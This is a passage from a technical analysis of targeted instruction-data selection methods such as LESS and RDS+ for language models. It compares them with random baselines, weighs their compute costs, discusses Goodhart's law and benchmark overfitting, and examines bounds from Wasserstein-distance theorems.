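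The team separates two uses of the method. Evaluation-aware targeting aims at the benchmarks the developer will test the model on. Evaluation-blind targeting aims at a varied set of other benchmarks and keeps the test suite out of the selection. The case for blind targeting is that people build benchmarks around tasks they consider useful, so text that resembles many different benchmarks should have broad value. If the developer adjusts the selection after seeing the final scores, it becomes evaluation-aware. By this standard, the DCLM filter was evaluation-aware, at least for the benchmarks that guided the search for positive examples.

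Still, hidden and explicit targeting can differ in strength. A team that tries several candidate sources and compares average scores uses the benchmarks to make relatively few decisions about the data. BETR ranks documents against thousands of individual benchmark examples, so it can fit the data to the benchmarks much more closely. Every method does seem to have a target, but some may narrow a model more than others.

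### Gains that depend on the set-up

The sceptics accept the use of a target but doubt that elaborate selection helps enough to justify itself. Their first complaint is about baselines. Almost any instruction tuning may help a pretrained model, so a good score after training on selected data does not show that the selection helped. A random sample might have worked as well, or the model might already have been able to do the task. Nayak and colleagues note that papers on targeted selection often omit the base-model baseline. In their own experiments, random samples often matched or beat popular methods, and in some settings even the best method did not improve on the untrained base model.

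The advantage should shrink as the budget grows, because selection has to include weaker candidates once the closest matches run out, and a large random sample will contain many of the useful examples anyway. When the budget equals the whole pool, every method selects the same data.

Methods such as LESS aim to lower the loss on the query set, but users care about correct answers. Xia and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because a lower loss doesn't always bring higher accuracy after instruction tuning, where the model may have to write a long response. Nayak and colleagues likewise found that closeness in gradients predicted the loss on the query set more consistently than it predicted test performance.

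In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2025) found that none of the selection strategies they studied consistently beat random selection. They imagine a developer who has to choose a strategy for selecting 10,000 examples from Dolly, a set of instructions written by Databricks employees. The developer tests several strategies with fewer examples and picks the best one, Cherry, which turns out to be the worst at 10,000. To avoid this, the developer would have to test every strategy at 10,000 examples, which could easily cost more than training on the whole dataset.

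Diddee and Ippolito studied selection for general instruction-following, using criteria such as response length, diversity or a quality score from GPT-3.5. None of their strategies used a query set. They conclude that selection looks more useful when the developer has a known task in view, the situation LESS was designed for. Their results are a good reason to insist on random baselines, but only indirect evidence about targeted selection.

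The argument from cost applies to targeted methods directly. Most studies compare methods at the same number of training examples and leave out the computation that went into choosing them. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, look for the best selection under a limit on the total:

C_train(S) + Σₓ C_score(x) ≤ K

Here C_train(S) is the compute needed to train on the selected subset S, C_score(x) is the compute needed to score candidate x, and K is the compute available. The sum covers the entire pool because a method has to score even the candidates it rejects. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it once. If the same model is used for scoring and training, gradient selection therefore takes at least as much compute as one training pass through the entire pool.

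Yin and Rush estimate that selecting data with LESS from a pool of roughly 100 million tokens takes 8.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. By their per-token figure, training a 7-billion-parameter model once on the whole pool would take about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so training on everything would use less compute than selecting. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the full pass takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and LESS adds only about a sixth of that if the smaller model still does the selecting. BM25, the word-matching formula, needs some 10⁸ operations, which is negligible in either case.

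Their experiments, with over 600 trained models, broadly match this arithmetic. On MMLU and BBH, BM25 and a small embedding model gave better results than LESS for the same total compute when the trained model had 7 or 13 billion parameters. At 70 billion, LESS did better than both. Yin and Rush estimate that gradient selection becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about ten times the size of the model that selects the data. Reusing the stored gradients for several target tasks also helps, but with a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS needed 20 different tasks to outperform the simpler methods.

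Defenders of LESS can reply that if irrelevant data damages the wanted skill, as Xia and colleagues suspect, then training on everything is no substitute for selection, however little compute it takes. The formula that Yin and Rush fit to their results largely excludes this possibility because it assumes that all methods reach the same performance in the end, although the measured scores do not depend on that assumption. They also found that LESS did best when they counted only the compute used for training. The methods they recommend for using less compute, BM25 and the embedding model, also compare candidates with benchmark examples, so their study is a weak argument against targeting, even though it is a strong one against compute-heavy scoring.

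### When a measure becomes a target

If targeted selection works and requires few resources, a different objection becomes more pressing. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, a developer might have to choose between two batches of data. A batch of legal textbooks would raise a model's score on MMLU's law questions by two points and also help it explain contracts. A batch of multiple-choice quizzes would raise the score by five points and help with little else. A developer who chose by score would take the quizzes, and the higher score would be a less reliable measure of how much law the model can use.

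This can happen even if no test questions leak. People care about an MMLU score because they treat the benchmark's 57 subjects as a sample of academic knowledge in general. That inference assumes that the test questions represent MMLU and that MMLU represents the wider field. Keeping the test questions out of the selection protects only the first assumption. If developers use MMLU examples to choose the training data, the model gets extra practice in what MMLU happens to cover, and the benchmark no longer represents the rest of academic knowledge.

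The Apple team applies Goodhart's law to its own work. Models trained on data chosen for its ten benchmarks did best on those ten but fell behind on other tasks, even though the ten had seemed varied, covering world knowledge, common sense and language understanding. The researchers see no conflict between this result and their defence of targeting. If every selection method has a target, Goodhart's law also applies to developers who adjust a "quality" filter until the scores improve, and BETR only does the same thing faster. The researchers propose targeting a wider range of tasks than the usual evaluation benchmarks.

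Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes familiar complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them over time and build models that exploit accidental patterns in the data. In an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these criticisms but points out that benchmarks have worked. Companies competed fiercely on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, for nearly a decade. Models' accuracy on ImageNet did not carry over to other datasets, but their ranking mostly did. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size.

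So competitive pressure alone does not necessarily ruin a ranking. Hardt argues that language models create a new problem, because evaluators neither know nor control what data the models were trained on. In classic benchmarks, competitors shared a training set, so a better result mostly reflected a better method. Now a model may rank higher because its developer trained it more on the kind of question in the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. Targeted selection is a deliberate and efficient way to do this preparation.

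Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training with knowledge of the test task "is not a malpractice", and they concede that what one developer considers an unfair advantage, another may consider a feature. They are concerned about comparing models that have had different amounts of preparation, so they propose giving every model the same training on the task before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) take up this idea as a way to resolve conflicts between benchmark rankings. With this shared training, developers could still use targeted data, but would gain less in the rankings from preparing for a particular test.

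### Where the views part

The disagreement is about five questions of fact. Does targeted instruction data raise scores more than the same amount of random data? Can a handful of examples, which researchers reuse in prompts and to choose checkpoints, represent a whole benchmark? How much of the gain comes from selected data that contains benchmark items or closely resembles them? Do the gains carry over to tasks whose examples were not used in the selection? And what can we infer about a model's general capability from its score on a benchmark that was used to select its training data?

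## Whether targeted instruction data beats random data

The best-known evidence for targeted selection is the original LESS experiment. Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 5% of their pool, selected either by LESS or at random. They ran each version three times, with a new warm-up set or a new random sample each time, and averaged the scores. They also tested the models after training on the full pool, after training on the query set alone, and without any instruction tuning.

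| Benchmark and model | Base model | Query set only | Random 5% | Full pool | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA, Llama-2-7B | 46.4 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TyDiQA, Llama-2-13B | 53.1 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| TyDiQA, Mistral-7B | 49.6 | 45.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 45.6 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
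| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| BBH, Llama-2-7B | 38.3 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| BBH, Llama-2-13B | 46.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| BBH, Mistral-7B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 56.0 |

Models trained on data selected by LESS scored higher than models trained on random data in all nine comparisons. The lead was smallest for Llama-2-13B on MMLU, at 0.6 points, and largest for Llama-2-7B on MMLU, at 3.7. Four of the nine leads are below 2 points, although Xia and colleagues describe the lead as 2 to 5 points across all models and benchmarks. One of the four, for Mistral-7B on BBH, is uncertain because they give the LESS score as 56.0 in their main results and 56.8 in an appendix.

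Training on data selected by LESS raises Llama-2-7B's TyDiQA score 9.8 points above the base model's. Random data alone accounts for 6.3 of those points, so selection adds 3.5. Comparing LESS only with the base model would make selection look almost three times as effective as it was.

Training on the nine TyDiQA query examples alone raised the same model to 52.8, about as high as 13,500 random examples did. Nine examples can hardly teach a model to read nine languages, so most of the first six points of improvement probably come from learning the answer format, a short phrase copied from the passage.

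Xia and colleagues trained on the query set alone for 100 steps, checked the model on that same set every ten steps and kept the best version. The trained models scored below the base model in six of the nine comparisons, by at most 4.2 points, and above it in three. This is more mixed than the paper's statement that the approach "drastically degrades performance". LESS did better than the query set alone in every case except Llama-2-13B on MMLU, so the selected examples usually teach the model something it cannot learn directly from the query examples.

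On MMLU, the two stronger models scored highest without instruction tuning. Training on data selected by LESS lowered Llama-2-13B from 55.3 to 54.0 and Mistral-7B from 62.4 to 61.8. Random data lowered both scores further, so LESS still beat random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pool may contain nothing more that helps these models on MMLU, which is plausible because the benchmark mainly tests knowledge from pretraining.

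Training on the data LESS selected also beat training on the full pool in five of the nine comparisons, including all three on TyDiQA. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool contains irrelevant or harmful data. With Llama-2-7B, however, the full pool was better by 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.7 on BBH.

These gains came from LESS, not from targeted selection in general. With Llama-2-7B, the word-matching formula BM25 matched random data on TyDiQA and beat it by about one point on MMLU and BBH. DSIR and the early hidden-state method did worse than random data on all three, so selecting data by a poor measure of similarity to the benchmark can be worse than selecting it at random. On TyDiQA, DSIR scored 44.5, which is below the base model.

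The model that selects the data matters too. In a single run on TyDiQA, Pythia-12B, an older and weaker model, scored 14.9 after training on random data and 32.6 after training on data that a smaller Pythia model had selected with LESS. But when three Pythia models each selected data for Llama-2-7B, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data.

### A second team and a larger pool

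Ivison and colleagues compared nine methods, including two random baselines. The unbalanced baseline samples from the pool as it is, while the balanced one takes equal numbers from each source dataset as far as possible. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained a separate Llama-2-7B model for each task. The pool held 200,000 examples in one round and 5.8 million in the other, and they did not run LESS on the larger pool.

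| Pool | Method | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Random, unbalanced | 52.7 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| 200,000 | Random, balanced | 50.7 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| 200,000 | LESS | 57.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 200,000 | RDS+ | 52.3 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 46.4 |
| 5.8 million | Random, unbalanced | 53.2 | 46.9 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| 5.8 million | Random, balanced | 50.9 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 41.1 |
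| 5.8 million | RDS+ | 54.9 | 47.5 | 42.9 | 50.5 |

LESS beat unbalanced random data by 4.8 points on TyDiQA, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.3 on BBH. In the original experiment with the same base model, the gains were 3.5, 3.7 and 2.6. The gain therefore persisted on TyDiQA but shrank to less than a point on MMLU and BBH.

It is hard to say why, because the two studies differ in several ways. Ivison and colleagues used a different data pool, trained all the model's parameters instead of LoRA's small matrices, and included no solved examples in their MMLU prompts. The size of the test may also matter for BBH. Xia and colleagues used 920 questions, which gives a score near 40% a standard error of about 1.6 points. Repeating the training three times doesn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same questions. With the 6,511 questions that Ivison and colleagues used, the standard error is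 about 0.6 points. But Ivison and colleagues trained only one model per task for LESS and RDS+, so their differences of less than a point are also weak evidence.

RDS+ had the best average, but TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH contributed little to its lead. About 60% of its total lead over unbalanced random data came from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, where RDS+ scored 42.3 and unbalanced random data scored 18.4. Balanced random data scored 33.2 on the same test, so a better mix of sources was enough to produce much of the improvement. LESS did much worse than random data on the coding test, scoring 19.6 compared with 27.0.

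Ivison and colleagues found that four of the seven non-random methods or close variants they examined got worse on average when the pool grew, although a larger pool contains more suitable examples and should help a good selection method. Three of the four do not use a query set. Two of these select by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, and the third, IFD, selects by how little the question helps the model predict the answer. With the larger pool, the average score for the highest-perplexity examples fell from 34.2 to 30.4, and their BBH score fell from 33.8 to 23.9. A rule that selects extreme examples probably picks up more noise in a larger pool.

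The fourth method compares examples with the query set using NV-Embed, a large embedding model. With the larger pool, its average fell from 42.7 to 41.6, but the whole decline came from AlpacaEval, which fell from 24.0 to 10.9. The average of the other six scores rose slightly. With GTR, a smaller embedding model, the overall average rose from 42.1 to 46.4, mainly because of AlpacaEval, while the TyDiQA score fell from 52.4 to 45.5. The seven-task average therefore doesn't reliably show how a larger pool affects a method's score on any one task.

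RDS+ did improve with the larger pool. Most of the improvement was in AlpacaEval and in school mathematics, where its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9. On TyDiQA it went from slightly below unbalanced random data to 1.7 points above it. Its lead shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6 on MMLU and from 1.2 to 0.8 on BBH.

### Smaller budgets, newer models and other pools

Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000. To compare representations fairly, they used round-robin selection with every representation and averaged three runs. With Llama-2-7B, LESS vectors gave the best results on TyDiQA, BBH and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on school mathematics. On coding, random data was competitive with the best method when more examples were selected.

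Random data did worst relative to targeted data when the budget was small. As the budget grew, it caught up, and on TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro it often matched or beat the methods that do not use gradients. Part of the reason may be that the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text. With a budget of 10,000 examples, LESS chose shorter ones than RDS+ and the embedding method did for every task. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples help those two methods at large budgets.

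Results also depend on the rule used to fill the data budget. With LESS vectors, round-robin selection worked best at small budgets, and methods based on optimal transport worked better at large ones. The original LESS used a maximum rule, which usually did worse than either, so its experiment may understate how well gradient-based selection can work. Later comparisons often use the name "LESS" for a somewhat different method.

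Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models have trained on far more text, so Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. LESS vectors with round-robin selection still did better than the other representations on most tasks. But on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B without instruction tuning beat every instruction-tuned version, much as the stronger models in the LESS experiment did on MMLU. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool may lack useful examples, or that the model may have accidentally seen MMLU-Pro questions in pretraining.

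They also replaced the pool with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection with more mathematics, code and multilingual data. RDS+ and the embedding method now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, coding and school mathematics, but LESS still did better than the others on TyDiQA with every model. Random data was again competitive at larger budgets. This would make sense if experts had already removed most of the bad data from the pool, leaving little for selection to improve.

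Developers now often train models on long written solutions to hard problems, and selection has mixed results here too. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 such solutions from a pool of 93,000 for each of eight mathematics tests, using 50 example problems per test. The base model averaged 6.2. Random data raised this to 55.0, LESS to 57.0 and RDS+ to 58.2. Choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7, although that set contained about twice as much text as the LESS set.

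In programming, RDS+ scored slightly below random data on both tests (18.7 vs. 19.4 and 15.2 vs. 15.5). Selecting the longest solutions scored lower still. Selecting by length therefore can't replace targeting in general, but if a targeted method doesn't beat it in mathematics, the results don't show that the method's measure of relevance helps much there.

Lee and colleagues also found a possible reason for the weak results of gradient methods. In their mathematics pools, 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among the gradients, and these directions were similar across targets. Raw gradients therefore ranked candidates in much the same order for different tests. Their method, DeGMatch, removes the average gradient and the dominant directions before comparing candidates with the target. It averaged 60.7 in mathematics and beat random data on both programming tests.

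A selection method can beat random data on MMLU without targeting MMLU. Diddee and Ippolito compared random data with four untargeted strategies, such as choosing the longest responses, in over 60 set-ups with LLaMA-7B. Random data was the worst choice on MMLU alone but competitive on the average of seven tasks, especially at larger budgets. The MMLU scores were mostly between 33% and 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so small differences in how well the models handled the answer format could have decided the order.

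### A theorem about diminishing returns

Nayak and colleagues support the pattern across budgets with a theorem. It concerns the most that ideal selection could gain over random data. The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average distance that one set of vectors has to move to match another. S* is the subset of B examples with the smallest such distance to the query set Q, and R is a random sample of B examples from the pool D. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

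L(R) − L(S*) ≤ C [ c Δ B^(−1/d) + Δ √(ln(1/δ) / 2B) + W₁(D, Q) + W₁(S*, Q) ]

Here L is the loss on the test set after training on the given examples. Δ is the diameter of the region that contains the pool's vectors, and d is their number of dimensions. C depends on how sensitive the model is to its training data, and c depends only on d.

The proof has three steps:

- Under the theorem's assumptions, two training sets that lie close together produce models with similar test losses. The difference is at most C times the distance between the sets.
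- The distance from R to S* cannot be greater than the length of a detour from R to the whole pool, from there to the query set, and then to S*. This gives three distances to add up.
- The first of these, from the random sample to the pool, shrinks as the sample grows. Its expected value accounts for the term with B^(−1/d), and the square root allows for an unlucky sample.

Nayak and colleagues conclude that the possible advantage of selection falls as the budget increases. The first two terms of the formula do fall as B increases, but we can only tell whether the formula explains the experiments by putting in their numbers.

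LESS vectors have d = 8,192 dimensions, so the factor B^(−1/d) falls only from 0.9992 at a budget of 500 to 0.9989 at a budget of 10,000, a decrease of about 0.04%. Halving the factor would require multiplying the budget by 2^8192. The square-root term falls by more than three quarters over the same range, but for δ = 0.05 it starts at only 0.055Δ and ends at 0.012Δ, so it matters little unless c is very small.

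The other two terms don't fall as the budget grows. The distance between the pool and the query set stays the same, and the distance between S* and the query set tends to increase as the best matches run out. If the budget equals the whole pool, S* is the pool, and the bound is at least 2C · W₁(D, Q). But random selection without repeats would then pick the same examples, so its true disadvantage would be zero.

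In the experiments, the gap in loss on MMLU-Pro between random data and data selected by LESS shrank as the budget grew. Nayak and colleagues plot the gap beside the curve B^(−1/8192) and call the two qualitatively aligned. But that curve is almost flat over this range, and a nearly constant upper bound allows a steady gap as well as a shrinking one, so the theorem doesn't predict the convergence they observed.

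This would change if the vectors had a lower effective dimension. Nayak and colleagues point out that they might lie close to a surface with far fewer than 8,192 dimensions. Between the two budgets, the factor would fall by 6% with d = 50, by 26% with d = 10, and by half with d of about 4. The 50 dominant directions that Lee and colleagues found suggest that gradients have a simpler structure than their length implies, though this is only a rough guide to their dimension.

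The theorem also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss does not have this shape. And the result is about test loss, which need not track accuracy. The better reason to expect diminishing returns is still that the closest matches run out.

### What selection costs

The scores so far don't account for the compute used to select the data. For LESS, computing a candidate's gradients at four checkpoints takes about as much compute as training on it for four epochs. The pool in the original experiment has 270,679 examples, so scoring it takes the equivalent of about 1.08 million training passes, where one pass means training on one example once. The warm-up and the final training add about 54,000 passes each, for a total of 1.19 million.

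Training on the full pool for four epochs also takes 1.08 million passes, while training on the random 5% takes only 54,000. So for one target, LESS needs roughly 10% more compute than training on the full pool and 22 times as much as random selection. With Llama-2-7B, LESS scored 2.2 points higher than the full pool on TyDiQA but lower on MMLU and BBH, despite the extra compute.

This agrees with Yin and Rush's estimate that gradient methods are worth using only when the trained model is about ten times as large as the model that selects the data. For perplexity methods, they estimate a ratio of about five.

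RDS+ takes less compute, and Ivison and colleagues estimate when its benefits justify that compute. By their formulas, scoring a candidate takes a third of the compute needed to train on it for two epochs. Scoring the pool of 5.8 million candidates therefore takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million examples. If the developer selects only 10,000, scoring takes nearly 200 times as much compute as training.

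Targeted selection becomes more worthwhile as the training budget grows, because scoring the data takes the same amount of compute regardless. Ivison and colleagues put the turning point at roughly 326,000 examples. Their model trained on that many examples, selected for all seven tasks together, came within 0.1 points of one trained on the full pool and, by their formulas, needed about 40% as much compute.

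This saving is real, but it does not come from better scores on MMLU or BBH. At this budget, RDS+ averaged 50.9 over the seven tasks, compared with 47.5 for balanced random data. On MMLU it scored 50.2, below both random baselines (51.5 and 52.2), and on BBH it scored 44.7, between the two. It beat both only on TyDiQA, with 56.3 compared with 55.3 for the better baseline.

The results were similar with a newer model and data pool. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ beat the better random baseline by 1.0 point on TyDiQA and 0.4 on MMLU, and trailed it by 2.0 on BBH.

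Using small models may greatly reduce the computation needed to select data. Nayak and colleagues computed LESS vectors with SmolLM models of 135 million parameters and used them to select training data for Llama-2-7B, which is about fifty times larger. The selected data matched or beat random data on all five tasks. However, data selected with a Pythia model of similar size did no better than random data on several of them, and no one yet has a dependable way to predict which small model will select well.

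### How far the gains hold for each benchmark

The gain from targeted data is most robust on TyDiQA. LESS beat random data by 1.6 to 3.5 points across all three models in the original experiment, and by 4.8 points in the study by Ivison and colleagues. It also remained the best method on TyDiQA when Nayak and colleagues changed the models and the pool. A single run can still be misleading, because scores varied by more than five points across the six LESS runs by Yang and colleagues, which differed only in their warm-up sets. The gain also depends on using gradients to select the data, as LESS does. RDS+, which doesn't use gradients, showed no advantage over random data on TyDiQA with the smaller pool and only a modest one with the larger pool.

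One likely reason is that some data suited to TyDiQA is rare in the pool. Xia and colleagues note that LESS chose more examples from Dolly for this target, probably because Dolly has many questions answered from a given passage. Dolly makes up only 6% of their pool, so a random sample would contain few Dolly examples.

LESS beats random data on MMLU by 0.6 to 3.7 points, but this advantage is unreliable. Its usefulness is also doubtful, because the stronger models scored higher before tuning than after tuning on either LESS-selected or random data. LESS can limit the drop in score when a developer has to instruction-tune the model anyway, for example to make it follow requests, but not tuning it may be better if the only goal is a higher MMLU score.

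The evidence for BBH is the least conclusive of the three. The gains from LESS range from 3.6 points with Llama-2-13B to 0.3 in the larger test by Ivison and colleagues. On the Dolci pool, methods that use less compute often did as well as LESS or better. With Llama-2-7B, training on the full pool gave a higher BBH score than LESS and took slightly less compute.

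## Whether a small, reused example set can stand for a benchmark

On TyDiQA, where the advantage over random data is most robust, LESS selects training data by its closeness to nine examples. If those nine represent the benchmark poorly, the method will fit the model to them rather than to the benchmark. The researchers reuse the same nine examples after selection, which increases this risk.

### One set of examples, three uses

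LESS uses gradients from the query examples to rank the candidates. Xia and colleagues then use the same examples to choose a checkpoint. They train for four epochs, evaluate the model on the query examples after each one, and run the test only on the best checkpoint. The query examples also appear in the prompt during the test, so a Bengali test question comes with the Bengali query example as a demonstration.

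Xia and colleagues caution that this last step might bias the final test result because the query set is so small, citing TyDiQA's nine examples. They say they did not find that the bias affected comparisons between methods in practice, but they give no figures.

This reply is plausible for the choice of checkpoint. Every experiment, including those with random data, uses the same procedure. The test questions are not used to choose the checkpoint, so a lucky result on the nine examples does not carry over into the test score. A noisy choice will sometimes miss the best checkpoint, which should lower the scores of all methods by similar amounts.

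LESS selects data that should help the model predict the answers to the same examples that later appear in its prompt, while randomly selected data is chosen without using those examples. If this makes the model better at using that particular prompt, part of LESS's lead over random selection would disappear with a different prompt.

One way to check is to take the prompt examples from outside the query set. Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) say they did this in *TRIM*, which presents a selection method that compares candidates with the query set token by token and uses the model's attention weights to decide which tokens matter most. In their experiments, LESS still beat random data by 3.4 points on MMLU, 2.3 on BBH and 3.7 on TyDiQA, each within about 0.3 points of its original lead.

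This would suggest that the shared prompt contributes little, but some of the numbers that Nagaraj and colleagues report may come from the original set-up, in which the prompt and the query set are the same. Their scores for the base model match the original ones to the decimal on all three benchmarks, which is unlikely with different prompts and different evaluation software. They also describe their TyDiQA measure as exact match, although the identical figure in the LESS experiment is an F1 score.

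Reusing the examples can also be defended, because a developer with only a few examples of a task would have to use them for everything. This is a good reason to put them in the prompt, but a weaker reason to choose a checkpoint with them, since the developer could keep the last checkpoint instead.

Other methods rely even more on the query set. Yang and colleagues' method, TACS, warms up the model on the target examples alone, and they also use these examples to set the length of the warm-up. For TyDiQA, they split the nine examples into three groups of three, warm up on two groups and check the result on the third, then rotate. This procedure led to 64 passes through the data for TyDiQA and only two for MMLU and BBH. The gap may reflect a real difference between the tasks, but each TyDiQA check used only three questions.

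### How precisely a few examples measure a model

Suppose a model answers a share p of all possible questions correctly. On a random sample of n questions, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For nine examples and an expected accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the score is √(0.25/9), or about 17 percentage points. One more correct answer raises the score by 11 points.

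Two checkpoints of one model usually agree on most questions, so comparing them is somewhat easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. Suppose one checkpoint is truly two points better because it alone is right on 6% of questions and the other alone is right on 4%. The last column of the table gives the probability of picking the better checkpoint by comparing their scores on the query set, with ties broken at random.

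| Query examples | Standard error near 50% accuracy | Chance of picking the better checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (TyDiQA) | 17 points | 56% |
| 69 (BBH) | 6 points | 70% |
| 285 (MMLU) | 3 points | 86% |

Choosing a checkpoint with nine examples is only a little better than chance. The figures for TyDiQA are illustrative, because its F1 score gives partial credit. For a given average, scores vary most when every answer earns either full marks or nothing, so 17 points is an upper limit at an average of 50. The figures also apply only to choosing a checkpoint, since the precision of the final TyDiQA result depends on the 1,713 test questions.

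In results from Yang and colleagues, using validation data to choose a checkpoint brought no visible benefit on TyDiQA. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on seven different parts of the Dolly dataset and reported scores for both the last checkpoint and the one that did best on validation data, presumably the same nine examples. The chosen checkpoint scored lower than the last one in five of the seven cases, and the averages were almost equal, at 46.8 for the chosen checkpoint and 46.9 for the last.

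Researchers could avoid the problem on MMLU, where the official validation set would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points, and on TyDiQA, which has a large training split. BBH has no official validation set or large training split.

The nine examples could be nearly useless for measuring accuracy on TyDiQA and still be a good guide to which training data resembles it. Marking an answer right or wrong gives one bit of information, whereas the gradient of one example has thousands of entries even after projection.

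### Distance, loss and correct answers

To find out how good a guide the query set is, Nayak and colleagues trained models on data at different distances from it. They used round-robin selection to rank the whole candidate pool from closest to the query set to furthest, and split the ranking into ten equal bands. They trained a separate Llama-2-7B model on the first 500 examples from each band, then measured each model's loss on the query set and its score on the test set. They repeated this for the gradient vectors of LESS, the hidden-state vectors of RDS+ and the vectors of a small embedding model.

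With LESS vectors, the loss on the query set rose steadily from the nearest band to the furthest on all five target tasks. With the other two representations, distance predicted loss poorly. The furthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss, as with RDS+ on BBH and the embedding model on MMLU-Pro.

This is good evidence that the LESS formula works as intended. But the loss is measured on the same examples that guided the selection, so a low value does not mean that the model can handle new questions.

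Test scores followed distance less closely. With LESS vectors, they fell clearly with distance on four of the five tasks. But in the nearest band, the embedding model's data gave better test scores than LESS's data on four tasks, despite a much higher loss on the query set. The exact ranking may be partly due to chance, because LESS did better on most tasks in the experiments across different budgets, which averaged three runs. Even in those experiments, LESS had the lowest query loss on every task but not always the best test score.

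Nayak and colleagues then divided the nearest band into ten smaller ones. Distance in gradient space still predicted the loss on the query set, but test scores differed little between the smaller bands. Ranking by distance thus helps separate useful data from unsuitable data, but ranking more finely among data that is already reasonably close adds little. This may also explain why LESS and LESSER can select mostly different examples and still push a model in similar directions.

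Gradient distance still predicted query loss for newer models, but its link with test scores weakened on BBH and coding for SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B. With the Dolci pool, gradient distance again predicted query loss well and test scores less consistently.

TyDiQA gives the clearest case for a tiny query set, because nine examples were enough to separate data that helped the model from data that harmed it. Yang and colleagues ranked the Dolly pool with their own scoring method, using only the nine TyDiQA examples, and trained on seven separate slices of the ranking, each 5% of the pool. The base model had an F1 score of 42.0. Training raised it to 63.6 with the top slice and 43.8 with the middle one, but lowered it to 27.3 with the bottom one.

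The nine examples probably convey mainly the form of the task, which many Dolly examples share. A few examples can specify a format completely, but the five questions for an MMLU subject such as professional law cannot cover what a lawyer knows. This may be one reason the gains from selection hold up better on TyDiQA than on MMLU.

### Why a lower loss can come with fewer correct answers

Xia and colleagues also plotted loss and accuracy for successive checkpoints of their three main models, and found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the query set was not always the most accurate. They suggest that selecting data for a different objective might work better.

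Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct letter, while accuracy depends only on which letter ranks first. Imagine two questions:

| | Correct letter, before | Best wrong letter, before | Correct letter, after | Best wrong letter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| Question 2 | 45% | 40% | 40% | 45% |

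Before training, the model gets only the second question right, and afterwards it gets both wrong. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the correct letter's probability, so the average loss falls from 1.55 to 0.92 even though accuracy falls from 50% to zero. That probability rises a lot on the first question, though just short of what would change the model's answer, and the small drop on the second question is enough to make its answer wrong.

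On BBH, the reference response includes written reasoning, and LESS averages the loss over all of its tokens. This average can fall because the model predicts the reasoning better, even if it becomes less likely to give the correct answer. For example, a worked solution might have 50 tokens, with only the last giving the answer. If training lowers the loss on each of the other 49 tokens by 0.1 and raises it on the last by 1, the average falls by 0.078, but the probability of the correct answer drops by almost two thirds.

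To compute the loss, researchers give the model the correct reasoning up to each token and measure how well it predicts the next one. In the test, the model continues from its own reasoning, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. On TyDiQA, the loss and the test score also differ because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, whereas the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the reference wording.

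A lower loss is still useful evidence. In the distance experiment, the bands with low loss usually had better test scores when the vectors came from LESS. But the loss is not precise enough to decide between two methods that are close.

### A bound with a part that selection cannot change

Nayak and colleagues also analyse the gap between the query set and the test set mathematically. Let S be the selected data, Q the query set and T the test set, with B, M and N examples respectively. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the test loss of a model trained on S. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

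L(T; θ(S)) ≤ W₁(S, Q) + W₁(Q, T) + L(S; θ(S)) + ζ √((2/c′) ln(1/δ)) + λ

where ζ = 1/√B + 2/√M + 1/√N

W₁ is again the Wasserstein distance. L(S; θ(S)) is the loss on the selected data, which is high if that data is noisy or contradictory. The term with ζ accounts for chance variation in small samples, and c′ is a constant below √2. The last term, λ, is small only if the pool contains some subset that would train a model to do well on S, Q and T together.

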